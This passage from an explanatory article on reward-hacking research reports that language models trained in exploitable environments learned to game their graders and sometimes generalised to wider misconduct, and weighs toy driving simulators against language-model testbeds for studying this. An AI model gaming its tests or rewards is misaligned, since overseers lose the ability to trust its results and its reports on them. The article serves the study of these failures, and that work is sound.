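| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

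Most of the smaller model's misconduct came from a single test, so the overall average makes the problem look broader than it was. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model, but the difference was less certain for the smaller one because its comparison model had also drifted towards misconduct.

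The documents themselves may be partly responsible. Anthropic had found that the documents caused no misconduct before reinforcement learning, but in the replication they increased misconduct in the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model. When the researchers combined the documents with a prompt describing the exploits, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to game its tasks but misbehaved less than before. Learned gaming can evidently spread to other conduct, but not reliably, and it is still unknown why the models differ.

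Researchers can't study this with a driving network, because it can only steer and change speed. A network that has learned to block a ramp has no way to also do something like frame a colleague.

### The case for toy testbeds and the case against

Golechha and colleagues compare experiments on misaligned models to biologists' use of model organisms, species that are convenient to study and may teach us about others. They look for a model that shows a likely and harmful behaviour, acquires it as a real system plausibly could, and costs little to make. They add that these aims conflict.

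Experiments on toy cars cost the least. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, so five runs with different random seeds would cost $13 million. Five DeepRacer runs cost about $5. The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 per run, even though its language models are small.

Another advantage of the simulator is that researchers can change only the reward on the merge road and see its effect. Outsiders who compare commercial language models cannot do this, because the models differ in training data, rewards and much else that the developers keep secret. The simulator also records every car's commute, so researchers know the true reward for every run, whereas Xiaomi could count only the exploits its graders confirmed.

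The main objection is that the behaviour arises differently in large models. A driving network usually starts with random weights and discovers an exploit by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with knowledge of programming, of how graders work and perhaps of reward hacking itself. Dharna and colleagues argue that such abilities can "supercharge" existing failures. A remedy that works against trial and error may fail against a model that can read the grader's code. Researchers who test only toy cars could also overlook remedies that work on language models. A plain instruction cut gaming sharply in several language-model tests, but a toy car cannot benefit from one.

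Small language models in purpose-built environments avoid part of this dilemma. The programming exercises in *SimHack* and the testbed from EleutherAI have secure tests that supply a true reward, and the models can read instructions. But these researchers planted the loopholes themselves, so they knew where to look. The agent that attacked Xiaomi's environments, by contrast, found many exploits that the developers had neither seen in training nor blocked.
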